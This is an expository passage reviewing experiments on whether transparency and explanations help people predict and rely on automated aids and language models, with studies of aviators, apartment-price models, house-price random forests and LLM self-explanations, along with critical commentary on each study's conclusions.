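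The transparent displays increased the aviators' workload (p = .002), although Vogl and colleagues had predicted a decrease. The aviators also handled their several tasks less efficiently with these displays. The displays did not significantly raise trust (p = .098). Letting aviators decide when to hand over a task raised trust more (p = .002).

The aviators were also better at understanding the situation and projecting what would happen next with the displays that showed less (p = .005). This is some evidence against the idea that transparency makes a system more predictable, but these measures concern the aviators' awareness of the situation, so they don't show that the aviators became worse at predicting the automation in particular.

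In the vehicle task, by contrast, the fuller display lowered workload ratings (from 57.6 to 53.0 in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment), probably because it did some of the participants' arithmetic for them. An aviator who is tracking a circle and listening for a call sign can carry on without knowing why the automation has taken over the fuel tanks, so the explanation is one more thing to read.

People need time to absorb even useful information. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants in the vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The more transparent display improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Students in the 2024 vehicle experiment had taken 11 or 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so many of them would have run out of time under a 12-second limit.

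Vogl and colleagues recommend that military aircraft hide the automation's reasoning by default and show it on demand or in selected phases of flight. This is sensible for busy pilots, but it goes further than their experiment, in which the aviators did not choose what to see. A pilot who has to ask for an explanation must first suspect that they need one, and must have time to read it.

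## Does the argument hold for systems that learn their own rules?

Most of the aids in these experiments followed rules that people had written. An operator could learn such a rule, as the argument for input transparency requires. Many newer systems derive their rules from data, so their operators may see every input and still not know how much weight each one has or how the system combines them.

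A model that predicts apartment prices in New York City is a simple case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted it to sales on the Upper West Side:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One apartment in the study had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. Another had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. Someone who saw only these figures would probably expect the model to put a much higher price on the first. Its predictions were $1.17 million for the first and $1.19 million for the second. (They sold for $1.25 million and $649,000, so the model was badly wrong about the smaller one.)

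Anyone with the formula can work out both predictions, but a person without it has to infer the weights from examples. If they know that the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, they can generally determine the two weights and the constant from three apartments and their predicted prices. With eight inputs, they need nine apartments. Few people can solve nine equations in their heads, and many learned models have no fixed weight for each input, because the effect of a second bathroom may depend on the number of bedrooms.

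### Predicting a model's predictions

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a new input. It measures predictability more directly than the measures in the ship and vehicle experiments, where people decided whether to accept advice they had already seen. If the model predicts a price m and the person guesses that it will predict u, the simulation error is |m − u|.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured this error as part of four online experiments with 3,800 people. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both versions of the model gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the tests. Because everyone saw the same inputs, the experiments tested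 what people gain from also seeing the rule.

In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted it significantly better than everyone else. People who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

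The finding about the eight-input model came from an unplanned analysis, but it appeared in both experiments. It is a problem for the argument because these participants had all the inputs and the exact rule. People who saw no weights may have relied on a rough sense of prices from the ten examples, which was apparently a better guide than doing eight multiplications. A pilot could not use the autopilot's capture formula in flight, and these results suggest that giving people a rule too long to apply can be worse than giving them no rule.

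### Better prediction without better decisions

Being able to predict the two-input model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average by copying the model. People who saw its two weights departed from its predictions about as much as people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights departed from that model's predictions.

Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to correct some of the model's large mistakes. The last apartment in the first two experiments was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it predicted an unreasonable price of about $1.5 million. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this price than people who did not (p = .003 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the second). For the real apartment with one bedroom and two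 bathrooms, people who saw the weights made significantly less accurate estimates, but did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, which used only the two-input model, people who saw the weights again did worse on two unusual apartments. This disadvantage was no longer significant when participants read in a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

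Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected that people anchored on the model's high price after working it out. But seeing the weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

A pilot study for the third experiment hints at another reason. Before seeing the model's predictions for new apartments, people who had seen the two weights gave estimates that were closer to those predictions. They seem to have adopted the model's rule as their own. Someone who values every bathroom at $350,000 can predict the model very well, but will make the same mistake as the model about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

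The message about unusual apartments resembles the written warning that might have helped students with snow forecasts near six inches, and its success is some evidence that such warnings work. However, the experimenters knew in advance which apartments would mislead the model, because they had read the weights and noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A real system would have to detect such apartments itself. Seeing the rule helped researchers who had time to study the formula predict the model's mistakes, but it did not help participants who were pricing one apartment after another.

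### A model too complex to display

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. The model used ten inputs, including living area, year of construction and garden size, and its rule was too long to fit on a screen.

One group saw its predictions without explanations, and another also saw a score for the importance of each input. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to change for the output to change. Here the output was a price 50,000 lower. A point explanation gave one value for each input, such as a living area of 95 square metres, and an interval explanation gave a range, such as 90 to 100. (These figures are invented.)

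For the first 20 houses, participants saw the inputs, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the inputs and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. None of the explanations significantly improved their ability to predict the model's output.

Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interval explanations improve "model understanding". They base this on the first 20 houses, where the interval group estimated true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. But a person can get better at judging house prices without getting better at predicting the model's output, and the interval group showed no such improvement on the direct test. The groups may have done equally well on that test because all of them could learn from examples. Everyone had seen 20 predictions before the test began,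 and saw the model's prediction after each guess.

For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The researchers hid three of the ten inputs for half of these houses. When all ten were visible, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. When three were hidden, the groups did not differ significantly, and all of them chose the model more than half the time. Relying on the model was sensible in those cases if it still had the hidden inputs.

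This part of the study comes close to testing input transparency, but it measured only reliance. Röber and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the model's output while some inputs were hidden, so they can't say whether hiding inputs makes a learned model harder to predict.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text, can have billions of weights. Displaying them would be useless to a reader, but the model can produce an explanation of its answer in plain words. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, that is, without matching how the model reached its answer.

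Researchers can test whether such explanations are useful without settling whether they are faithful. They can measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who reads a model's explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed question. Suppose a model answers that a cheetah could not outrun a car because most cars can go faster than 70 miles an hour. A reader can infer that the model would give the same answer about a sports car. The explanation helps much less with a question about a ten-mile race against a horse, where stamina matters.

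*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets two requirements for a good explanation. The explanation should be general, so that readers can infer the model's answers to other questions, which they can't do if it only restates the answer. It should also be precise, so that readers' inferences match what the model does and don't leave them confident but wrong.

Readers might predict many answers correctly without any explanation, so a fair test needs a comparison. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor P makes two predictions:

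without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer, e is its explanation and x′ is the input with a changed question. The benefit of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the two.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, needed some general knowledge. The researchers instructed volunteers to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own. The table shows how often the volunteers were right for each kind of changed question.

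| How the new question differed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by language models (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers' confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand a model, but these results are better evidence that explanations make people feel they understand it.

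The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and less useful when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would label police work dangerous.

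Explanations seemed to help much more when other language models made the predictions, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from the models guessing more often, because they could decline to make a prediction. Language models are also a poor substitute for people, since Hong and Roth found that a model's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

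Explanations do not reliably help readers predict a model's answers, even when the readers are themselves language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from a small and a large model on five such readers of varying ability, and the explanations helped none of them. After the explaining models had additional training, their explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made specific, confident claims about what would change their answers, and these claims were often wrong. The paper contrasts this with a positive result by Mayne and colleagues and suggests that the difference may lie in the tasks.

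### Judging whether the answer is right

An explanation that doesn't help people predict a model's next answer might still help them judge the current one. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study reprinted in Sun's thesis, tested this with fact-checking. A language model judged whether claims were true, using two documents as evidence. The 208 participants each considered eight claims and decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

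One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. The uncertainty explanations showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. All three groups saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could click to open the documents.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the model's verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. The three groups used 71% to 76% of the correct verdicts and 32% to 39% of the wrong ones. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

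Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, the explanations in 52% and the certainty figure in 31%. Every participant had access to the documents, which were the model's inputs, so the experiment can't show how much input transparency improved anyone's decisions. Warren and colleagues go too far when they say that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the model successfully. The explanations also seem to have replaced some reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had explanations.

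The certainty figures were a poor example of output transparency. The researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was no more common with correct verdicts than with wrong ones. People still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The scale was also confusing. In one example, the model judged a claim false "with 31% certainty", which most readers would take to mean that the claim was probably true.

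*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an AI system's explanation from the effect of its answer. In the first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

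A second experiment with 100 students also found no significant benefit when the AI's answer came with a written explanation, a picture highlighting the parts of the puzzle that had most affected the answer, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. But each group had only 20 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right on 60% of them.

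| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over its answers alone. About 16 of these came from agreeing with more correct answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. This is the rare case in which people with an aid clearly outperformed both the aid and people who saw only its answers. (The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

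Written explanations may suit logic questions because the passage contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A student can compare each step with the text and spot one that doesn't follow, much as an operator can catch a calculation error by looking at the inputs, whereas in the visual puzzles students had to translate words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but caution that the experiments also used different AI models, whose explanations and probabilities differed in quality. The probabilities for the logic questions were often very high even when the AI was wrong, so students had little warning of its mistakes.

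### Why seeing the prompt is not enough

People who use a language model usually write its most obvious input, the prompt, so they can see all of it. But Hong and Roth's volunteers, who saw the whole question and the model's answer to a similar one, correctly predicted its yes-or-no answer to the new question only 61% of the time. When the new question reversed an assumption, they were right less than half the time.

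Unlike the drone's operator, the writer of a prompt has no rule for predicting the answer. They don't know which words will affect the answer or what the model has learned about the subject. Two prompts that mean the same to them may produce different answers.

The prompt may not be the whole input either. A company that offers a language model can add instructions that users don't see, and the system may also draw on earlier messages or retrieved documents. Settings can also affect the result without appearing on the screen, as the altitude at which the autopilot began its capture did. For example, Cohen and colleagues could not record the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, because the chat interface they used did not show it.

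Randomness limits prediction even for someone who knows everything else. If a model answers "yes" to a particular prompt with probability p, and otherwise answers "no", the best possible prediction is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

When p is 0.7, nobody can predict the answer more than 70% of the time, even with the full prompt and all the model's weights.

A prompt does allow some broad predictions. Someone who asks for a letter in French can be almost certain that the reply will be in French, though they can't predict its wording. If they only need to know the language, the model is predictable enough.

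People can also predict a reliable model's output by working out the right answer themselves, as the drone's operator could do with a survey map. But this doesn't help someone who is asking the model because they don't know the answer.
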